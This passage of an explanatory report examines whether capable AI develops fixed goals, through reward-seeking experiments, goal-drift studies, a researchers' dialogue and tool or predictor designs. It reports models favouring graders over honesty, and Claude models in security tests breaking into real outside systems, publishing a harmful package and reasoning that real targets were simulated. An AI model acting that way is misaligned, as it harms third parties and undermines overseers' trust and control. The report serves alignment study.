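Neither side in 2022 had much evidence from capable models. Such evidence is hard to get, partly because models with different goals can behave identically. As long as the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what people intend, a model that aims to score well will act the same as one that aims to do what people intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing what models believed about their graders.

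The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, began with programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over users'.

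The researchers used this roundabout method for two reasons. A model that read "the grader prefers loops" in its instructions might not believe it, or might suspect a test and behave accordingly. And when the researchers changed a model's beliefs about only one party, the model tended to assume that the others agreed. For example, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

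The measure compares how often the two copies show a certain behaviour:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}-\ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

Here q₁ is the rate of the behaviour in the copy that believes the grader favours it, and q₂ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader favours the opposite. The logarithms stop the measure from shrinking when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. If Δ is zero, the model's beliefs about the grader don't change this rate.

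To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, there was little or no change.

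A further test involved honesty. The model had made a promise to a supervisor, and could complete its task only by breaking it. The table shows how often an early and a late version broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the first column, the documents also taught the model that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, so the late version usually did what it believed the grader wanted, not what it believed its developers wanted. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make the model more dishonest. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. The result is still just as worrying, because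 it suggests that the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

Training a model to cheat on programming tests had a similar effect. The average difference between the two copies was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat.

The finding may not hold for all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect didn't appear. The difference could come from something about o3's training, such as its amount or its mix of tasks, but we can't identify the cause from these two experiments.

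The o3 result partly supports Ruthenis's argument, because a single concern gained influence over a model's choices across many tests as training went on. But Ruthenis had predicted that systems would come to pursue the natural goal behind the reward, such as winning the race, and explicitly not the reward itself. The critic had asked why a system should settle on what its designers meant rather than what they scored. When the two differed, the later versions of o3 moved towards what the grader scored. The experiment also varies the amount of training, whereas Ruthenis's argument is about how varied the training is.

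### Why variety might favour thinking about the grader

*Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of what variety does. It divides a model's attempts at a task into two kinds. In one kind, the model reasons about how its work will be scored and acts on that. In the other, it just uses a skill specific to the task. The equations resemble the *replicator equation*, with which biologists describe how a successful type spreads through a population:

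$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\,(1-p)\,(s-\ell)$$

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its score, s is how often those attempts succeed, and ℓ is how often the others succeed. Suppose the model reasons about its score in 10% of attempts, and that 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the others. Then p grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. When p reaches one half, it grows at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. The habit spreads because attempts that include it succeed more often, and it spreads fastest when half of all attempts include it.

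*Physics of RL* adds that each success rate improves faster the more the model practices that approach. In the example, the specific skill gets nine times as much practice at first, so it may catch up before the habit of thinking about the score has spread very far. The habit would then have no further advantage. On a single kind of task, the habit wins only if it starts with a large enough lead or improves quickly enough.

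Training on more kinds of task changes this, because what is learned on one can help with another. Knowing a short cut through town helps only with routes, but a habit of correctly guessing what a grader will check might also help with proofs and programs. With enough kinds of task, the habit gets support from all of them and each specific skill from only a few. In the model, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more variety it needs to prevail over the specific skills. The relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the habit's starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

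All of this assumes that thinking about the score helps on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that improving at one doesn't improve the other. *Physics of RL* says this assumption is probably unrealistic, and proposes testing the model on small systems in which researchers can control each quantity.

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework, called "trait selection decomposition", is a way to measure the separate pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same total amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research reports that the framework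 held up in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

This is close to the second half of Ruthenis's argument, but differs in two ways. First, whatever works across environments spreads, and it needn't be a goal. A reader of *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Second, more than one thing can spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and the models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in domains outside the training. Training on varied tasks could therefore leave a model with a wish to please graders, a habit of honesty and a good general planner, and the mathematics doesn't require one of them to govern the others.

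### Is pleasing the grader a fixed goal?

"Please whoever grades this" could be a fixed goal even though it leads to different actions each time. The grader may want loops one day and comprehensions the next, so varied behavior from a model with this goal is not evidence against claim C. To test the claim, we would need to know whether the model has this goal in every context and whether anything inside the model changes it.

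The evidence so far suggests that models seek reward in some contexts. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a particular range of inputs. A model might reason about graders when programming, they say, but rely on other habits in ordinary chat. They measured reward-seeking only in coding environments. Even on tests meant to bring it out, the two versions of o3 took a final action aimed at the grader in only about 40% of transcripts. In some of the other transcripts, what the grader rewarded may have matched what the user wanted, but the results don't look like one goal controlling all of the models' behaviour.

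The models may also not have a single idea of what a grader is. Bronson Schoen, one of the paper's co-authors, writes that they don't always have one, though in enough environments they do reason about a literal "grader" and look for it. If "the grader" means a test file in one task and an imagined reviewer in another, and nothing connects the two inside the model, it would be more accurate to say that the model has several similar goals. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that models' literal-minded obedience to automated graders may be partly confined to situations where they believe a grader is present, and warns that removing their knowledge of graders could spread the same behaviour to work that people judge. This is speculation, but if it is right, when a model pursues the goal depends on what it can recognise, and developers could change that without meaning to.

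A model might also please graders to serve another goal. For example, it might want to avoid being changed, like the system that pursued R to protect X. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it is present. The two would behave differently in a task that the model was sure nobody would ever score. A model that wanted only approval would have nothing to aim at, while one protecting another goal could start to pursue it.

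## Goals that depend on the context, and whether they last

A *context-dependent goal* is one that a model pursues in some situations but not in others. For example, a model might try to please graders when it programs but not in ordinary chat. If such goals last, a system can be very capable without claim C being true of it. If they tend to merge into one permanent goal as systems improve, we may learn little about later systems by studying today's models.

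Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, two alignment researchers, argue about this in a dialogue called *Context-dependent consequentialism*. MacDermott, who also worked on the measure that gave the cheese-seeking mouse its score, separates two things that people mean when they call a system goal-directed:

- The system has a fixed goal that it works towards in every context.
- The system is able to work towards goals, and the context determines which goal it pursues, if any.

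MacDermott thinks that high capability implies the ability to pursue goals but not a fixed goal, and that a fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous than the ability alone. Gillen thinks that context-dependent goals are unstable, and that a capable system that reflected on them would end up with long-term goals that stay the same across contexts.

### A researcher that needs more computers

Their example is an AI that completes a six-month research project in machine learning. Both accept that the AI would need goals of some kind, since it has to choose an objective, break that into smaller ones, test ideas and revise its plans. If the AI could speed up the project by taking computing power that nobody had allotted to it, would it do so?

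MacDermott describes an AI that works hard at a project with the resources it has. It may know how to take more, but it sees no reason to. The goal of finishing the project explains why it runs one experiment instead of another, but not why it runs an experiment instead of taking someone else's computers. MacDermott counts this as context-dependence too, because the goal guides the AI's choice among only some of the methods it could use.

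Gillen first took this to mean a planner with added rules, such as a list of forbidden strategies. Gillen accepts that such a system could exist and remain stable, but thinks giving an AI the right rules would be about as hard as giving it the right goal.

MacDermott had a less tidy case in mind, in which an AI learns from records of human researchers. It might learn their tactics and how to combine them in new ways. If taking extra computers was not among those tactics, the AI wouldn't think of it, even though it had no rule against it. In the same way, Tuesday's route planner might find a way around any closed road without considering whether to take a rival firm's van.

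### From memorised to planned behaviour

Gillen places such systems on a range, from programs that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to programs that plan every action on the spot by working back from a target outcome. Programs in between have memorised more abstract patterns, which let them handle situations less like the ones they trained on. Gillen expects anything that can do original research to be fairly close to the planning end.

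MacDermott objects that a system needn't have one position on this range. It might choose its chess moves by looking ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard, regardless of their effect. MacDermott also thinks how much a system knows is separate from how much of that knowledge it uses to pursue goals. An AI could understand well how to take over other people's computers but never use that knowledge when planning an experiment. Further training might make it a superb researcher, and even lead it to some strategies its developers dislike, without making it search everything it knows for ways to succeed.

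Gillen thinks this separation holds for less capable systems but breaks down as they become more general. Gillen's reason is that researchers constantly notice that they lack some piece of knowledge, find it and use it in their plan. An AI that makes discoveries must have learned to do this in thousands of different situations. It would be odd if it could recall a theorem when its plan needed one, but not what it knows about computers when its plan needed computing power. Gillen allows that the pattern might have gaps, but thinks an AI with many gaps couldn't solve problems that everyone else had failed to solve. Gillen also claims that any highly original six-month project would contain more than ten parts that differ more from the AI's training than a search for extra computers does.

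MacDermott could not refute that last claim, though both admitted that "different" was poorly defined. But MacDermott doubted that retrieving knowledge works so uniformly. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It could then use this fact more easily in some plans than in others. Gillen replied that even if a fact is hard to retrieve, the methods of looking for it are general. Someone who can't remember a fact, whatever it is, can think of related things or ask where it might be written down.

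Gillen's argument is strong on what the AI could work out, but weaker on what it would do, which both of them agreed was the real question. A bank clerk may solve difficult problems all day and know exactly how to steal money, without treating theft as one of the solutions. The argument also concerns which methods the AI would use more than how long its goal would last. If the AI took the extra computers, this would show that the project governed a very wide range of its choices for six months, but not that the AI would still care about the project after that.

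They also disagree about what it means for a system to become more capable. MacDermott thinks it largely means storing the results of more useful computation. A chess program with excellent learned estimates plays better than one with crude estimates, even if both search ahead in the same way. Gillen replies that stored answers help least when a completely new obstacle appears. He counts any system that reliably overcomes such obstacles as a planner, however its parts work, and thought the language models of the time mostly lacked this ability. Current agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so either they have a good deal of this ability or stored patterns go further than Gillen expected.

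### Training in a quirk

Suppose developers train a capable model to answer only "blah" whenever a prompt contains the word "blah". MacDermott was more than 80% confident that the model would usually learn a simple switch that prints "blah" when the word appears and otherwise lets the model behave normally. On this view, the model wouldn't plan how to achieve the goal of saying "blah". Gillen pointed out that a planner could behave the same way if it found "blah" beautiful or expected punishment for leaving it out. The model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so it might run the same algorithm everywhere. Gillen came to agree with MacDermott about a single word, but not about longer behaviour.

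MacDermott's next examples are closer to the case of the extra computers. Suppose developers train the model never to use the letter "g" in its reasoning. It would probably find synonyms, but it might also become less likely to try techniques like "graph aggregation". Or suppose they train it using a second model that scores how closely its research resembles one scientist's style. MacDermott expects this to change which ideas occur to the model, without giving it the goal of resembling the scientist. The model would still plan competently but would overlook some good strategies. If training can have this effect with a research style, perhaps it can also make a model overlook the strategy of taking other people's computers.

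Gillen thought nobody could predict how the model would store the style. It might be a preference, a compulsion or hundreds of small biases, and some of these would last longer than others. After six months of reading other people's research, the model might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of idea. It could then practise having them, or ask other researchers how they do it. A mere habit might not survive this, but the model would probably keep a style it valued for its own sake.

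### Does reflection remove the limits?

Gillen expects context-dependent goals to be unstable mainly because a limit that makes a task harder is an obstacle, and a good planner gets around obstacles. Gillen guessed that MacDermott would answer that developers could train a model not to reflect, even when reflection would obviously help, and that this would make the model slightly less capable but much safer.

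A reader of *Context-dependent consequentialism* compared an AI with context-dependent goals to people who do skilled work for decades without asking what it is for, such as an accountant for the Nazis who thinks only about accounting. Gillen doubted that an AI could be like this and still be much more useful than people, because hard problems would require it to occasionally fail and rethink its whole strategy. The reader agreed that the example was weaker than it had first seemed, but suggested that the AI could rethink its methods freely as long as it never questioned anything above a certain level. But this restriction would have to hold through months of work on a nearly impossible problem, and it would make the problem harder to solve.

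Reflection leads a system to drop a limit only if it regards the limit as an obstacle. An AI that noticed it never used other people's computers might conclude that it had been missing an opportunity, or that leaving them alone was part of doing the job properly. Its conclusion would depend on whether it judged its habits only by the success of the project, which is close to what Gillen and MacDermott disagree about. Still, Gillen's argument suggests that systems will drop limits most often when they are stuck on a task, because that is when a planner has most reason to try something new.

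### Wanting and habit

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023) that a system can't succeed at long tasks without wanting things, in a behavioural sense. An AI "wants" an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We might say that a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long real-world tasks are full of surprises, so an AI that finishes them has to keep finding its way back to its target. Soares was replying to people who thought language models had disproved predictions of goal-directed AI. The models of 2023 didn't seem to want much, but they were also bad at long tasks.

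Critics accepted that the two tend to go together but thought Soares had overstated the connection. Suppose someone asks a language model how best to reach a result, asks again whenever an obstacle comes up, and has a machine carry out each answer. The combined system wants the result in Soares's sense, but anyone could redirect it by asking for something else, as a manager can reassign an employee. The goal also needs to last only as long as the task, so Soares's definition fits a context-dependent goal as well as a fixed one.

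Another view is that planning is itself one habit among others. For example, a driver setting off on a Saturday to visit a friend, along the motorway he uses to get to work, might take the exit for work out of habit. He realises his mistake only when he reaches the street where his office is. Perhaps people also make and carry out plans when a situation prompts them to, and a language model could learn to recognise such situations too. But once the driver notices his mistake, he turns round. His goal of seeing his friend overrides the habit, which is what Gillen expects of a capable planner.

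The same disagreement came up in 2026 among readers of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei objected to the assumption that AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, and wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found them far more psychologically complex. One critic replied that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, whatever any particular model is like. The critic argued that if a system didn't seek power in some form, either it would be too weak for what people wanted from it or someone could easily build a stronger one that sought power.

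A defender of Amodei distinguished consequentialist reasoning from "shaped cognition". A consequentialist programming agent asks what would make the software most likely to get written, and notices that taking over the world is one answer. An agent with shaped cognition has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can understand the argument for taking over the world without being moved by it. The defender thought people use both. Nobody could reach the Moon without reasoning about consequences, but experts in established fields often see the right move at once, while novices try to work it out and get it wrong.

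The critic answered that fierce competition teaches us more about consequentialism than examples of people reasoning badly.

The defender and the critic were partly answering different questions. The defender was predicting what current training produces, while the critic was describing what would win a contest with few rules. The critic could be right about the contest even if no existing model sought power. But the critic's point would apply to the systems people build only if seeking power helped with the jobs those systems get and their developers failed to prevent it.

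### Holding on to a goal over a long run

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news stories and emails that promoted the other goal but didn't order it to switch. The drift score compares how the model invests with and without this pressure. If it puts 80% of its money into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

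All four models drifted to some extent. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models to pursue only that goal greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the models first had to pursue profit as a means of cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal with very little drift even after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (fragments of text). The models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

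Arike and colleagues suspect that models drift because they imitate their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long, meaningless message, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the model's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They call this only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

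*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models showed almost no drift under the same kind of pressure. But many of these models did drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already strayed from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. The researchers also rewrote a model's instructions partway through a run, changing its goal from making a profit to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched when it reasoned first, but without reasoning it kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

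Programming agents can drift towards values they acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 requests and a standing instruction to favour one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Comments in the code contained arguments against the instruction. When told to favour efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth request. It drifted little in the opposite direction, from security towards efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy when the comments contained arguments for more useful data.

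Developers haven't solved the problem of drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable.

These studies mostly support MacDermott's view. What a model pursues depends on its instructions, its recent history and the comments it reads. If a model had one fixed goal, we wouldn't expect it to adopt another just because an earlier model had pursued it. Gillen can point out that newer models hold on to an assigned goal better, as they would if goals became more stable with capability. But GPT-5.1 both resisted pressure and switched immediately when its instructions changed, so it was persistent without being attached to a particular goal. The programming study gives Gillen somewhat better evidence, because some models seem to show a concern for security across different jobs, although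 often only when comments in the code prompted it.

### Agents that went beyond the test

Something like the example of the extra computers has now happened. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and analysed the first three in depth. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a practice target. Its instructions said it had no internet access and didn't say which systems were off limits, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

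In three of the four incidents, the model went outside after its task had stalled, as Gillen's argument would predict. An internal research model lost its target when the testing system shut the target down on schedule. Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run searching the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work.

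Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour worries Anthropic most, reached outside systems much earlier. It published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. To open the account it needed, it looked for a phone number, and then for money to pay for one. Getting the number and the money were instrumental goals, and Mythos 5 kept returning to its target as Soares describes.

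Mythos 5 also reasoned in ways that favoured continuing. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs only about 1% of the time. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted the possibility more often but behaved much the same.

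The model still seems to have kept a rule against harming real systems, but persuaded itself that the rule didn't apply. At one point it wrote that doing this to the real repository would not be okay, then decided that the repository was probably simulated. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was real, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. Gillen could fairly say that this makes little difference to the people whose systems the model enters.

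MacDermott can point to how narrow the behaviour was. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. In one experiment, researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone, whereas a system that pursued the result under all circumstances would have kept looking.

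The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, after reminding it to deal only with the systems named in its task. The reminder worked best when nothing came after it:

| Model's turns since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It resembles goal drift, since in both cases the model's recent activity influences it more than an instruction does. A fixed goal alone is hard to square with this effect, because it would not change between the reminder and three turns later.

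The incidents differ importantly from Gillen and MacDermott's example because breaking into systems was the kind of work the models had been assigned, so they didn't have to bring in a method from another domain. Anthropic later ran simulated tests closer to the example, using ordinary programming and data tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the models tested. So a model doing ordinary work may well try to get resources outside its limits, as Gillen expected, but more capable models didn't consistently do this more often.

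Training seems to explain much of the difference. Anthropic suspects that the main cause of the boundary-crossing was flawed training tasks that reward cheating. It also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was less biased when its training included more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these tasks, the model can't succeed and is rewarded only for accepting failure. This evidence supports MacDermott's view that training can build in limits that a capable model respects. But the newer models may behave better partly because they recognise when they're being tested. In a simulated version of the original incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, always after concluding that the situation wasn't real.

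None of this shows what happens to the goal once a model succeeds. Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing another package, and the early version of Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens. Both were still working on their assigned task. To test claim C, someone would have to let such a model finish, give it an unrelated task, and see whether the old goal still affected its behavior.

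## Capable systems built to have no goals of their own

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI that would be very capable but have no goals about what happens in the world. If a system never had a goal, the question of whether an old goal had survived wouldn't arise. Most of the proposed systems would still search for answers, and finding an answer can be a goal, so they wouldn't refute claim A. But if one of them could do everything a general agent can, it would show that capability doesn't require the kind of goal people worry about.

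### Tools that only give answers

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, shows you the best one and leaves the driving to you. He thought a far more powerful system could work the same way. It would calculate which action scored best on some measure, then show people that action and the reasons for it, without carrying it out.

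Such a tool could design drugs or prove theorems. It could be retargeted, and each search would end with an answer. But if it planned a factory too complicated for anyone to check, the people who built it would carry out whatever plan the search had found, including any harmful shortcuts.

The way developers score the answers can also introduce a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, considers an *oracle* (a system that only answers questions) that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such an oracle would have a reason to make the world more predictable. For example, a traffic forecaster might give answers that kept drivers on the same roads every day.

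The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outperform tools. One reason is speed, since a trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The other is that agents can be better at finding answers, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next. If he is right, a developer who wanted only the best tool would end up with something that acts, at least to direct its own thinking.

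The second reason, which relies on the value of computation, supports claim A. But a route planner that decides to study the tide tables needs only the goal of finding a good route. Branwen's argument is also about which systems will win a competition, and a tool that loses to an agent could still be generally intelligent.

### Collections of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2019 that a collection of AI services could have general ability, instead of a single agent. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. If a firm wanted a new warehouse, one service could propose layouts, another could check them against fire regulations and a third could estimate costs. If no existing service could do some part of the job, a service that develops other services would build one that could. The collection could therefore learn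 to do almost anything, and even automate AI research, without containing a system that had a goal beyond its current task.

Drexler accepted that people could use the same technology to build an agent with broad goals, but denied that they would need to. The part of his system most likely to have a goal is whatever coordinates the services. On a six-month project, something has to choose between the services and revise the plan. A person can do this, but then the project moves at a person's speed. A program that does it has a goal for six months, though it needn't have one afterwards. Drexler's proposal is therefore a better counterexample to claim C than to the claim that long tasks require goals.

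### Can a narrow system turn into a general agent?

A single service might be superhuman at its task, as AlphaZero is at chess. Jebari and Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that such a system could never become a general agent by its own efforts, however capable it became.

Their argument starts from a common philosophical theory that action requires both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, and improving a map doesn't tell you where to go. A system can acquire beliefs by observing the world, but it can derive a new desire only from one it already has. They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is very productive. If a system with that desire thought beating AlphaZero at chess would get it more paperclips, it would want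 to beat AlphaZero. AlphaZero wants only to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It can derive a desire to move a pawn from this, but not a desire for paperclips. It doesn't even want to win chess matches in general, or it would try to persuade people to play.

Jebari and Lundborg conclude that general agency can't emerge spontaneously in a narrow system. They concede that someone could give a system a productive desire by mistake. They imagine an AI that desires to produce iron from ore. Its makers think it is narrow because it isn't very intelligent, but as it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under people's houses. They think such a mistake is unlikely.

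Richard Ngo replied that a system can acquire desires by working out what would help it get something it already wants, or through a learning process that changes the system. A network trained to play the video game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends with at least something like a desire to win. Some such process must be possible, or no AI could acquire its first desire. Jebari and Lundborg do allow for outside influences, such as programmers and natural selection, but Ngo answers that it is arbitrary whether we count the learning process as outside the agent or as part of it. If training on varied tasks can produce a general agent, it makes little difference to us whether we call this spontaneous.

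Ngo also objected to calling AlphaZero superintelligent. If a system only had to be better than people at its own goal, a rock with the goal of doing nothing would be superintelligent, since people eventually have to eat. Ngo seems right on both points. AlphaZero shows that great skill doesn't require broad goals, but Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires success at many goals, and AlphaZero can pursue very few. Another critic pointed out that Jebari and Lundborg had overlooked imitation. A language model trained only to predict text may learn to behave like an agent because the people who wrote the text are agents.

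### Predictors that can depict anyone

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. To continue a crime novel, the model has to write the murderer's lines as well as the detective's. In 2022 a writer known as janus proposed calling such a model a *simulator*. On this view, the model can produce characters with goals without having those goals itself, much as the laws of physics can give rise to a chess player but have no goal of winning at chess.

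A related account calls a system *goal agnostic* if it meets two conditions. First, it can't accurately be described as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it has whatever its input. Second, an ordinary input is extremely unlikely to make it dangerous. The second condition excludes, for example, a machine with a switch that selects either a program that does nothing or one that tries to cause as much harm as possible. That machine has no unconditional preferences, but nobody would want it. A broad language model is supposed to be more like a machine whose switch has an astronomical number of positions, hardly any of which select the harmful program.

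Two games illustrate the argument that training produces a system with no goals of its own. Suppose a model learns to predict players of both ordinary chess and antichess, in which the aim is to lose all your pieces. If the model preferred to keep its pieces in both games, it would predict antichess players badly, and training would weaken that preference. As the data includes more kinds of people and programs, fewer preferences about the world could persist in every context.

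Training also discourages a model from making its own later predictions easier. Suppose "rain" and "snow" are equally likely to come next, but the text after "rain" is easier to predict. If the model gives "rain" a probability of 80% and "snow" 20%, its average penalty on that word is −0.5 ln 0.8 − 0.5 ln 0.2, or about 0.92. If it gives each word 50%, the penalty is about 0.69. Favoring "rain" doesn't make the later text any easier, because during this kind of training the next word always comes from the data and not from the model's prediction.

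A goal-agnostic predictor makes predictions without wanting to, whereas a system that wanted to predict might take over more computers so it could predict more. But a goal-agnostic predictor takes on a context-dependent goal when someone conditions it on one, for example by asking it to continue a conversation as a ruthless businessman. If someone then connects it to tools that let it act, it may do everything such a businessman would do.

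Some users will ask a model to play dangerous characters, and others may get one by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a model may infer that the kind of person it is imitating would have a goal such as self-preservation, even if nobody has mentioned it. A system could also cause harm through carelessness. One reader of the goal-agnostic account imagined a system that was superhuman at inventing nanotechnology but only slightly better than people at checking the consequences, and that caused a disaster nobody wanted. The account's author gave about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic design can be strongly superhuman and still usable.

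### Planning inside a prediction

The main objection to using predictors as counterexamples is that predicting a planner requires planning. Suppose the police ask a predictor which way a thief will drive out of town after a flood has closed streets that have never closed before, so no record of past escapes contains the answer. The predictor has to find the routes the thief might find, perhaps with a search algorithm like A*, and its forecast will change if the thief's destination changes. A reader made this point against Rohin Shah, who had given imitation as an example of an AI that acts without being goal-directed. The reader said that an AI imitating a person who pursues goals can behave correctly in new situations only by doing the same kind of calculation.

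This seems right, at least for a good enough predictor. But a predictor can plan the thief's escape without trying to bring it about. We could test this by telling the predictor that the police will act on its forecast. A predictor trying to help the thief escape would have a reason to name the wrong road, while one aiming only to be accurate would still give its best estimate of what the thief will do, given that the police may be waiting.

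Another difference is that a mediocre chess player who improves wins more games, while a system that predicts that player's moves correctly predicts more of their blunders as it improves.

The distinction matters less once a system carries out its own predictions. An imitator that works out what the thief would do and then does it will get the stolen goods out of town, whatever it is really directed at. Shah argued that even an imitator has fewer instrumental goals than the person it copies. If it found a new resource and wasn't sure the person would take it, it might ask, or wait and see. But this assumes that the imitator knows it is uncertain and keeps learning from the person. Shah agreed that if training ended while the person was pursuing one goal, the imitator would probably keep pursuing it after the person changed their mind.

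So a predictor can contain planning for any number of goals without adopting any of them. This is further evidence against claim C, but not against claim A, since the planning inside the predictor still aims at outcomes. A capable predictor therefore already contains most of what a capable agent needs, and someone could turn it into an agent by having a machine carry out its answers.

### Scientist AI

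*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post by Bengio, describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Bengio's alternative, *Scientist AI*, would keep prediction but drop imitation. It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but wouldn't act.

According to the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have very few ways to affect the world and no goals. The proposal counts a system as goal-directed only if it prefers one state of its environment to another. By the broader definition used in this report, Scientist AI would still have the goal of answering each question.

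Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the current design, which works in three stages.

**Sorting the evidence.** An ordinary language model learns to write what people write. Scientist AI would first turn each text into a statement about who said what. If a driver writes "The bridge is open", the data would record only that the driver wrote this. Only things like direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of running a program would count as observed facts. The system would treat everything else that might be true, including that the bridge is open, as a hypothesis.

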